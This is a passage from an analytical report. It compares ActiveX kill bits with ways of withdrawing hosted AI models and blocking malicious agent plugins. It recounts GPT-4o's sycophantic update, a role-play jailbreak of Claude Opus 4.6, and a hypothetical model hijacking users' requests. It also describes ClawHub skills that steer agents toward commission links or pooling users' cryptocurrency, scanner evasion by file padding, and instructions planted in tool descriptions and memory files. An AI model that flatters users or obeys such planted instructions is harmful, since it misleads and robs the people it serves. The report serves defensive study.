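Even so, the list was useful against attacks already happening. Dormann (2009), in *Microsoft Video ActiveX control stack buffer overflow*, dates public knowledge of the video flaw to 4 July. Two days later, anyone who read Microsoft's warning could block the control, and ten days after disclosure the kill bits began to reach most other users automatically. On the day of the emergency updates, Serna (2009), in *msvidctl MS09-032 and the ATL vulnerability*, pointed out that the kill bits worked against the attacks then in circulation. Repairing and rebuilding all the affected controls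 took far longer.

Reavey made a similar case to Internet News, saying that the kill bit was still very important for ActiveX but that the right place to fix a software problem was in the code itself. This fairly describes July 2009, when the kill bit gave Microsoft time to make repairs. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though, because no web page was known to need the video control and blocking it hardly affected users. In 2002, when many pages depended on the faulty database control, Microsoft had not felt able to use a kill bit.

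The kill bits also protected only the computers that received them. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the video flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Google Chromium CSS, Microsoft Windows, TeamT5 ThreatSonar Anti-Ransomware*). The listing obliged US government agencies to look for computers that were still exposed, more than sixteen years after Microsoft had released the kill bits. Computer Weekly gave the deadline for dealing with the flaw as 10 March. The listing does not prove that there were new attacks, because criminals had already used the flaw in 2009.

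## Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once, which Microsoft could not do with kill bits. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o, and in June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, switched off two models within hours of a government order. But people and businesses come to depend on particular models, and developers often keep older ones running despite known weaknesses.

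### How a request reaches a model

Programs use a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request contains the name of a model, much as a web page contained the CLSID of a control. The service looks up the name, passes the request to servers running the matching version, and returns the answer.

Some model names, such as Anthropic's `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, always refer to the same version. The shorter `claude-opus-4-5` refers to that model too. Other names can cover several versions over time, as when OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. OpenAI also tested new versions on a small share of users first, so two people who chose GPT-4o on the same day might get different models.

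The operator controls this lookup and can use it to withdraw a version. It can disable the version so that requests for it fail, restore an earlier version under the same name, or redirect requests to a different model. Users don't have to install anything.

Anthropic disables a model when its planned retirement date arrives. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of model names and retirement dates, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date, requests for the model return error 404 ("not found"). The model's shorter name also stops working, instead of silently redirecting requests to a newer model.

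A redirect would be closer to the Phoenix bit, which loaded a repaired control whenever a page requested the faulty one. Either method saves people from editing every page or program that contains the old name. Microsoft had to deliver its redirects to each computer, but the operator of a hosted service can change one record on its own servers.

The Phoenix bit normally redirected to a newer control, but when the latest version of a hosted model is faulty, the quickest repair is often to return to the previous version. Nobody can reinstall the disabled version the way attackers could reinstall an old control.

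A substitute model is harder to trust than a repaired control, which usually had the same functions as the original. Two models may answer the same question differently, which can break a program that needs answers in a certain form. The new model may also reject requests that the old one accepted. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a program changes their "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. A program that changes this setting for Opus 4.6 would stop working if Anthropic redirected its requests to Opus 4.7. A customer who got no error or notice might not discover the redirect until the new model's answers caused trouble.

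### Restricting a model without shutting it down

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up what seems to be the first systematic toolkit for dealing with a hosted model that proves dangerous after release. They divided the possible measures into five kinds:

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain people or groups, or serve only those on an allowlist |
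| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of users |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter out dangerous answers, limit how much text the model can consider at once, or stop customers fine-tuning it |
| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, or stop the model using tools such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it |

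A developer that runs a model on its own servers has far more choice in how to restrict it than a kill bit offered, since a kill bit either blocked a control in the browser or did not. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a hypothetical case. A company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes it practical for users to build agents that run for long periods. Some people use these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts emergency services and other critical customers it has approved in advance. The model keeps running while investigators look for the culprits.

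The toolkit comes with a procedure adapted from cybersecurity, which covers preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Much of it is about preparation. A company should decide in advance what would trigger each measure, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. In another invented case, staff discover that something is hijacking other users' requests to a model. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the plan and orders an emergency shutdown without asking anyone. The team later finds that the model was doing the hijacking.

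None of this works unless the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models and recommend contracts that oblige any partner holding a copy of the weights to carry out the developer's decisions.

O'Brien and colleagues also expected companies to hesitate to withdraw a model, because doing so costs money, damages their reputation, and may lead customers to move to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, when few other products depended on either. They feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that many other products used.

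### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company intended the update to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of users and more recent data. The update also made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

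OpenAI monitored users' reactions over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the harm while the faulty version was still running. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would get it later that day.

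The faulty version was in full use for about four days, and OpenAI spent more of that time recognising the fault than removing it. Microsoft began delivering automatic kill bits for the video control ten days after attackers' use of the flaw became public. OpenAI had an easier task because it could restore a version people had been using shortly before.

Several kinds of test had failed to catch the fault. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests dealt mainly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process specifically measured it. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the trial, which it later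 called the wrong decision.

Users' approval was a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also used that approval in training, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial was therefore likely to favour the behaviour that the training had encouraged.

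OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a release even when the measurements looked good. It had released this update without advance notice, and it promised to announce subtle updates in future. The model was still called GPT-4o, so users could not tell from the name that they were talking to a different version.

### Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

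Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they flag as dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

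Customers could also get Fable 5 through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered it through Amazon Bedrock, its own service for using models, and through a version of Anthropic's platform (AWS, 2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. The government used its export control powers after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was.

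The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Software developers quickly noticed the withdrawal. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the programmer Simon Willison recorded one last successful request before the service began returning 404 errors. Vercel, whose AI Gateway gives customers access to other companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all of them and said it did not know whether the model would return. Any program that relied on Fable 5 needed its own fallback, or someone had to change the model name in its requests.

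In the terms O'Brien and colleagues used, the government had ordered a user-based restriction, but Anthropic could comply only with a shutdown. Anthropic could stop the models because it controlled the servers, but it could not identify users from that control alone. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that developers would find it especially hard to identify people who reached a model through another company's application. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to establish every user's nationality beforehand, which many customers might reasonably have disliked.

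Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline for the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearance after two weeks of negotiations. The clearance worked as an allowlist, which was practical because Mythos 5 had only a few selected users.

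The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. It had been available for three days before the order and was then offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic had to restore the model separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and promised to do so as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes what one Japanese reseller of Anthropic's models found on 1 July. Bedrock listed Fable 5 as active in five regions, up from two in June. A request routed within the United States succeeded, but requests through the global routing option failed. Mantle, another way into Bedrock, returned error 404 in all five regions.

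Classmethod could not identify the cause of the failures. It had not tried Mantle in June, so Fable 5 may never have worked there, and it ran its tests before 3 am New York time, when the restoration may still have been under way. Amazon also announced that the model was back through both Bedrock and Anthropic's platform on AWS. Even so, the tests suggest that one successful request does not confirm that a model has returned everywhere. Someone checking that a model has been withdrawn would likewise need to try every region and every way of accessing it.

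### Additions to the toolkit

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic redirected individual requests. If a classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested moving users to an older model while the developer repaired a new one. Anthropic's method instead lets people keep using the new model for requests the classifier allows. AWS's later documentation for a successor, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as valid fallbacks for requests the model refuses.

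The Phoenix bit redirected every request for a blocked control, whatever the page used it for. A classifier has to judge each request, and it sometimes makes mistakes, such as sending harmless work to the older model or letting a dangerous request through. Telling users about the redirect improves on the Phoenix bit, because they can take the change of model into account when reading the answer.

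Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a shared scale for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Its draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

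A company could use such a scale to choose between a filter and a shutdown, and to explain its choice to a government. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and to set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It did not say what score would lead it to withdraw a model.

Developers have published little about what they would do if a model began acting against them. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that an outside group, Guidelight AI Standards, graded five companies on their published plans for containing such a model. OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five, mostly because it had paused some of its work after an incident and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. A company may have better plans that it hasn't published. A lawyer quoted in the coverage said a company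 could face a claim of deceptive marketing if it broke a very specific safety promise.

### Businesses and users who depend on one model

Many businesses build a particular model into their work. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to find each affected automation and choose a newer model for it. Microsoft faced a similar problem with its faulty database control in 2002.

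Developers can make planned retirements less disruptive. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and lets customers download a record of which models they have used. It emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but advises those on cloud platforms to check which dates apply. OpenAI lets organisations switch on older models in ChatGPT for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Businesses had no such notice when Fable 5 disappeared, so contracts and fallbacks arranged beforehand matter more in an emergency.

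Individual users can also resist a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to switch to another model for work such as developing creative ideas.

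OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, together with several others. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, but ChatGPT was so large that this was still a great many people. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to make their own substitutes.

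This time OpenAI did retire GPT-4o and the other models, but only in ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that they would remain available through the API, so people could still use GPT-4o if they could write a program that used it or find one that did.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) observed that some users had grown attached to a model known for trying to please them. OpenAI had rolled back the April 2025 update because it showed an extreme form of the same trait. If people like a model partly because of its fault, their complaints about losing it are a poor reason to keep it. But they may still need time and help to give it up, which abrupt removal does not provide.

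### Older versions left in service

Releasing a safer model does not protect people who keep using an older one. In August 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for sexually explicit material ten times. Anthropic's rules forbid such material, but the model produced it every time.

TechCrunch was following up on work by an anonymous British researcher, who had used role-play and psychological pressure over several messages to get past the safeguards. According to DoNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 被曝易遭越狱生成露骨色情内容*, a machine-written summary of the report, this method also worked on Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted it. Anthropic acknowledged the weakness, described it as low-harm and said it was improving safeguards with each new version.

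Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) objected that all three vulnerable models were still available through Anthropic's API, and two of them through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Opus 4.6 was also far from obsolete, with roughly 1.17 million API requests on a single day that August, according to Scott. The researcher had reported the weakness through Anthropic's bug bounty programme but received only automated replies.

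Unlike Microsoft with installed ActiveX controls, Anthropic could have disabled Opus 4.6 on its own service, but it chose to keep the model available. That choice is defensible for a weakness that mainly produces explicit text, since a sudden shutdown would have disrupted many businesses that had no use for such material. It is harder to defend for applications used by children, whom a filter on the model's answers might have protected without forcing anyone to change models.

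In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.6 as "active", its term for a model it fully supports and recommends. It had promised not to retire the model before 5 February 2027, and Google Cloud gave the same earliest date. Such promises help customers plan, but they may make a developer reluctant to withdraw a model early over a moderate weakness.

A model that Anthropic has retired from its own API may still be available through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed Claude service, which set their own retirement schedules. Anyone withdrawing a model for safety reasons would have to make sure that any cloud companies offering it withdrew it too.

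### Weights kept after withdrawal

Developers may keep a model's weights after they stop offering it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to make old models available again. Haggstrom notes in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic retires models partly because the cost of serving them rises roughly in line with their number. Storing weights is much cheaper than keeping servers ready to run them.

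One retired model has already become available again in this way. Anthropic formally retired Opus 3 in January 2026, but later described it as still open to all paying subscribers of its chatbot, and to API users on request. The British researcher's method worked on this same model in August. Users therefore can't tell from a "retired" label whether a model is still available.

Keeping the weights lets a developer reverse a mistaken withdrawal and lets researchers study what went wrong or compare the model with later ones. Destroying them, the most drastic measure in O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit, would prevent both. But someone could steal stored weights, and switching off the public service would not affect the stolen copy. The developer would have no more control over that copy than the publisher of an open-weight model has over a downloaded one.

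## Blocking plugins already installed in AI agents

The company behind an AI agent could block a harmful plugin when the agent tries to load it, as Microsoft did with ActiveX controls. Many existing safeguards act only when someone downloads a plugin, so they don't affect copies already installed.

### From the listing to the running plugin

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, gets its plugins from catalogues called marketplaces. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user picks a plugin, Claude Code copies it to the computer and loads that copy at the start of each session. The model can then use the plugin's skills and tool servers.

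Delisting affects only the first of these steps, while revocation stops the agent from loading the installed copy. Even then, a session already open may keep using the plugin. For example, when Claude Code updates a plugin on disk, the running session keeps the version it loaded at the start.

Users can also connect tool servers to an agent directly. Most do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for linking AI systems to outside tools and data. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how this works. The user adds the server to a settings file. The entry for a local server contains the command that starts it, while the entry for a remote server may contain only a web address. The agent contacts each server, collects the names and descriptions of its tools, and sends these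 to the model with the user's request. The model chooses a tool and the agent runs it.

Blocking installed plugins is the AI case closest to ActiveX, because a common host loads other people's code and could first check the code's name against a blocklist. But Internet Explorer was by far the most important host for controls on web pages, whereas the same tool server may run in many agents. Li and Gao tested four agents (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). A block in one would not protect people who use another.

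### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. Users get plugins, known as skills, from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In late January 2026 attackers began uploading malicious skills. According to a timeline by Secure Blink, they uploaded at least 14 between 27 and 29 January, and by 1 February there were more than 230 malicious packages on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub.

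The security company Koi (2026) then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Their instructions looked professional but told the user to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version could also record what the user typed.

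Two of the other six skills worked as advertised but had a hidden line of code that gave an attacker control of the computer. The line ran when someone used the skill to search a betting market, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

Other researchers arrived at very different figures. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious. Koi's first count works out at 12%. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, had analysed more than 3,016 skills by early February and flagged hundreds. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49, or about 2%, as likely malicious.

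The marketplace was growing so fast that the results depended heavily on the date of the count. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub then had more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8%. The teams also looked at different selections of skills and used different tests. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against a general list of security risks in applications built on language models, while VirusTotal had an AI model summarise what each skill did. An audit would miss any skill that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's first figure is probably the most useful, because it covered the whole marketplace and Koi published the names of the skills it counted.

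Koi gave ClawHub its full list. According to Unit 42, ClawHub has since removed the skills from these early campaigns or marked them as malicious. OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to scan every published skill. ClawHub bundles the skill's files, computes a hash of the bundle and checks it against VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has not analysed that bundle before, ClawHub uploads it for a scan. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal rates harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case the verdict changes.

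A changed verdict stops new downloads, but people who already have the skill must remove it themselves. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* directs them to a separate command-line program for this. According to ClawDocs, an unofficial guide, installed skills don't update on their own either, so a publisher who made an honest mistake in a skill could not deliver a fix automatically.

Koi offered a partial remedy called Clawdex, which compares the skills on a computer with Koi's list of malicious ones. It does roughly what a blocklist in OpenClaw would do, but protects only people who install it. Clawdex is itself a skill, and by mid-February Koi was finding malicious skills that posed as security scanners, so users had reason to be wary of skills like it.

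Removing a malicious skill did not remove the malware that someone had installed because of it. Unit 42 found that some of the fake updaters also scheduled a recurring task on the computer, which kept the attackers' connection open after the skill was removed.

### Skills that passed the scanners

Unit 42 examined ClawHub again between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, were already checking new skills. It found five malicious skills that people could still download. The researchers were looking for skills that had escaped detection, so the small number is a poor measure of how common these were.

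Two of the five skills were disguised as assistants for TradingView, a service for following financial markets, and used much the same trick as the February campaign. ClawHub's automated checks had passed one and reached no result on the other. In a third skill, omnicogg, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of filler to a text file because many scanners skip very large files.

Another security company, JFrog, had publicly exposed omnicogg in March. In mid-May ClawHub was still offering it, and VirusTotal still rated it clean. Better scanning might have caught it, but so would a reliable way to get outside researchers' findings to the people who could block the skill.

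The last two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, gave advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and told the agent to always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, instructed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents, and sell it later to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

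After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. Deleting money-radar from ClawHub would not by itself stop installed copies from fetching the publisher's list. The list was on a website that ClawHub did not control, so the publisher could still change what those copies recommended.

### A tool server that copied its users' emails

An earlier case involved a tool server for Postmark, a service that businesses use to send email. Postmark published the code of its official server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and released it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

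According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as expected, and developers recommended the package to their colleagues. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every email, including any password resets, invoices and internal memos, to an address belonging to the package's developer. The agent could not detect this because each email also went to its proper recipient and the tool reported success.

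Estimates of the damage are rough. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. Paubox reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most downloads happened in a single week. Either way, the estimated number of victims depends mainly on Koi's guess about active use.

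Koi asked the developer for an explanation. He did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion protected people who had not yet installed it, but existing copies kept forwarding email. Koi told users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email since the change.

A blocklist in each agent could have stopped those copies if its entries were precise enough. An entry for "postmark-mcp" alone would also have blocked Postmark's official server, which was not malicious. The entry needed to specify the npm package and version 1.0.16 or later. The agent would also have to check for the package name and version in the command that started the server, because the label above that command in the settings file can be anything.

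With ActiveX, the newer version of a control was usually the safe one, and attackers tried to bring back the old one. But the newer version of postmark-mcp was malicious, so people who had neglected to update were safe.

### What registries remove

The official MCP Registry is a central list of tool servers. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* explains that the registry holds descriptions and installation instructions, while npm and similar sites host the programs. Each entry has a status, normally "active". Other catalogues copy the entries and present them to users.

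Under the Model Context Protocol project's moderation policy, the maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that do not work. They remove a server by changing its status to "deleted", but usually leave its description readable. Catalogues that copied the entry may then drop it, but the policy does not require them to. It also includes no instruction for agents to check a server's status before starting one that is already installed.

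The MCP Registry's maintainers do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities, so a legitimate server with a dangerous flaw stays listed as active. They prefer to keep the registry open and leave stricter judgements to other catalogues, and they warn users to assume little or no moderation. Microsoft, by contrast, most often needed the kill bit to block legitimate components with dangerous flaws.

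The maintainers had discussed catalogues that were slow to update in a GitHub thread, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, after a developer who worked on two Microsoft registries, NuGet.org and the Visual Studio Marketplace, raised the problem. If the registry deleted a malicious server, other catalogues would go on offering it until they next checked the registry, which some might do rarely. The developer suggested a public log of deletions, so that catalogues could follow changes without downloading the whole list each time.

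A maintainer replied that the registry held no code, so deleting malicious programs was up to npm and similar sites, but called this view "perhaps naive". The project would probably also need a central way to withdraw servers, but it had no long-term staff for the work, and nobody had yet proposed a design. Another participant suggested labelling malicious entries and keeping them in the registry, partly so that nobody could resubmit them. The "deleted" status does something similar, though catalogues still have to check for it.

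According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub moderators can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, which makes it unavailable on "public install surfaces". These actions, even revocation, also amount to delisting, because they apply to new installations. ClawHub does not repair other people's code, so it tells people who find a vulnerability in someone's skill to report it to the publisher.

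Delisting can come very late for a popular skill. Rotifer, which sells its own scanner, reported that ClawHub had delisted its most-downloaded skill after about 311,000 downloads. ClawHub had flagged the skill as suspicious, which doesn't prove it was malicious. Repeated downloads by the same people may have inflated the figure, but many copies were presumably still in use.

### Hosts that act on installed copies

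Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, goes further than the kill bit did by automatically uninstalling blocked extensions that users already have. Extensions add features to the editor, and *Extension runtime security* warns that they can do anything the editor itself can, including reading files and running other software. Microsoft keeps a blocklist of extensions it has confirmed as malicious and some that depend on vulnerable code, and it also removes these from its marketplace.

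In 2009, researchers got around the kill bit by using one control to load another that had been blocked. Uninstalling an extension prevents this because it leaves nothing to load. It also makes a mistaken listing more disruptive, so Microsoft needs to investigate an extension before listing it. Microsoft (2025) reported in June that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Blocking all 136 on suspicion might have taken 26 harmless extensions away from their users.

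The blocklist covers extensions. A tool server added to Visual Studio Code through a settings file is not an extension, so the blocklist would probably not have blocked a copy of postmark-mcp installed that way.

Claude Code lets the owner of each plugin marketplace decide whether delisting a plugin also revokes installed copies. A description of the marketplace format published by SchemaStore in April 2026 includes an optional setting called `forceRemoveDeletedPlugins`. If the owner turns this on, Claude Code uninstalls any plugin that the owner removes from the marketplace and flags the removal to users.

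This design is simple and needs no separate blocklist, but it works only if the marketplace owner is honest and attentive. An attacker who runs a marketplace has no reason to turn the setting on. Removal may also be slow, since Claude Code presumably has to refresh its copy of the catalogue before it can detect that a plugin has been removed. By default, it refreshes automatically for most official marketplaces but not for third-party ones, where fast removal is likely to matter more.

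When a user removes a marketplace, Claude Code uninstalls every plugin that came from it. But losing access to a marketplace does not uninstall its plugins. Someone who signs out of an organisation's account can no longer see the plugins in its private library, but the ones they have already installed keep loading.

Companies can also buy or build controls for agents that lack them. Cisco's DefenseClaw lets administrators block, disable or quarantine OpenClaw skills. Blocking a skill stops new installations but does not affect skills that are already running. Disabling it prevents an agent from using the installed skill's tools but does not stop anyone installing the skill elsewhere. An administrator would therefore need both commands to deal with a malicious skill, whereas one kill bit blocked the copies already on a computer and any that arrived later.

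GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, lets an organisation restrict its staff to tool servers from a private registry. This is an allowlist, but it relies on names like a blocklist does. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* states that Copilot compares only the server's name or ID, and that users can bypass this check by editing their configuration files. A user could presumably give an unapproved server the ID of an approved one.

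An installed ActiveX control was harder to disguise, because Windows used the CLSID both to find the control and to check whether it was blocked. Changing the CLSID in a web page would have made the page load something else or nothing. GitHub now recommends a different method, based on the server's address, in settings that users cannot override on their own machines. For a remote server, the address works more like a CLSID, because an agent needs the right address to reach the server.

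### Attackers who choose new names

The people behind ClawHavoc wanted to keep their skills available, so they published dozens of near-copies under names such as "youtube-summarize" followed by random letters. Blocking one would have left the others in place. Honest publishers of flawed ActiveX controls had no wish to evade the kill bit.

Blocking by hash doesn't solve this problem, because attackers can keep publishing altered versions of their own skill, each with a new hash. Banning the publisher's account is more effective, although the attacker can open another.

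Blocking what the skills have in common may work even better. Koi traced the Mac malware from ClawHavoc to a single internet address, and Unit 42 found that the server there was still supplying malware more than three months after researchers first exposed it. A company that blocked the address on its network would have stopped many of the skills at once, including some that nobody had identified. It would not have stopped the TradingView skills this way, because they used a different server.

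### Servers that change after approval

The code of a control installed in Internet Explorer stayed the same until somebody installed another version, but a remote tool server can change at any time without a new installation, name or address. Someone may approve a server that reads their calendar and later find that it also requests their files.

Li and Gao found that agents reloaded a server's tool descriptions when they restarted or when the user switched the server off and on. A malicious server could put instructions to the model in these descriptions, which the agents did not check. An agent could save a hash of the descriptions when the user gives approval and ask again if the descriptions change. This would catch careless attackers, but a server can keep the same description and do something different when the agent uses the tool.

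A new owner may also make the change. Many catalogues link to code on GitHub, and if a developer renames or deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put a malicious server at the same link. Li and Gao collected data on 67,057 servers from six registries and found 304, fewer than one in 200, that could be taken over this way after an account name change. Users of an affected server could receive the attacker's version as an ordinary update.

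An honest publisher can use the same freedom to repair or shut down a remote server for everyone at once. A blocklist is needed mainly when the publisher is malicious, has lost control of the server or no longer maintains it.

Removing a tool during a conversation can also confuse an agent. Li and Gao found that the model might try to use a tool that had appeared earlier but no longer existed, and that if two servers offered tools with the same name, the agent might use the wrong one. An agent that blocks a plugin should therefore tell the model that the tool is gone, and refuse any request for it instead of looking for another tool with the same name.

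### Instructions in plain language

An ActiveX control was a compiled program that Windows had to load before it could run, whereas a skill may be only a page of text instructions for the agent. When OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal scans, it acknowledged that a skill with harmful instructions in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature".

Such instructions can be hard to judge even for a careful reader, because many legitimate skills need to read files, run commands or use someone's accounts. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub's scanners therefore compare what a skill does with what people would expect from its description. The test is reasonable, but money-radar might come close to passing it because it did recommend financial products.

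A skill's text is also easy to copy elsewhere. A malicious skill could tell the agent to save an instruction in its memory or in another file, and the agent might still follow that instruction after the skill is removed. ClawDocs' *Skill Verification* advises people who have removed a malicious skill to check SOUL.md, a file that shapes how their OpenClaw agent behaves, as well as the computer's scheduled tasks and browser sessions. A blocklist that recognises only the skill would miss changes made in any of these places.

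### Stolen passwords and keys

Uninstalling a plugin does not recover anything it has already sent to an attacker. Stolen passwords and access keys keep working until someone changes or cancels them. Likewise, a kill bit could not recover what attackers had already taken through an ActiveX control. But a flawed control did no harm until its user visited a malicious page, so most people who received a kill bit in time had lost nothing. A malicious plugin, by contrast, may steal everything its author wants the first time it runs.

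People who have installed a harmful plugin need a warning as well as a block. The warning should explain what the plugin could reach and when it became dangerous, so they know which passwords and keys to replace. For postmark-mcp, those were any sent by email since version 1.0.16. OpenClaw says that ClawHub's security policy provides for public notices when a platform failure means users must change credentials or otherwise protect themselves. A public notice may not reach everyone who installed a particular skill, but an agent that finds the skill on the computer where it runs could warn the user directly.

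## Recognising a withdrawn model in its copies and fine-tunes

An AI model has no equivalent of the CLSID, and anyone can rename a downloaded copy. To refuse a withdrawn open-weight model, a host would have to recognise it by its weights or its behaviour.

Labels are little help in identifying copies and fine-tunes. Publishers on Hugging Face can state which model theirs came from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models there name no parent. Someone who wanted to keep a withdrawn model in circulation could leave the field empty.

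### Hashes

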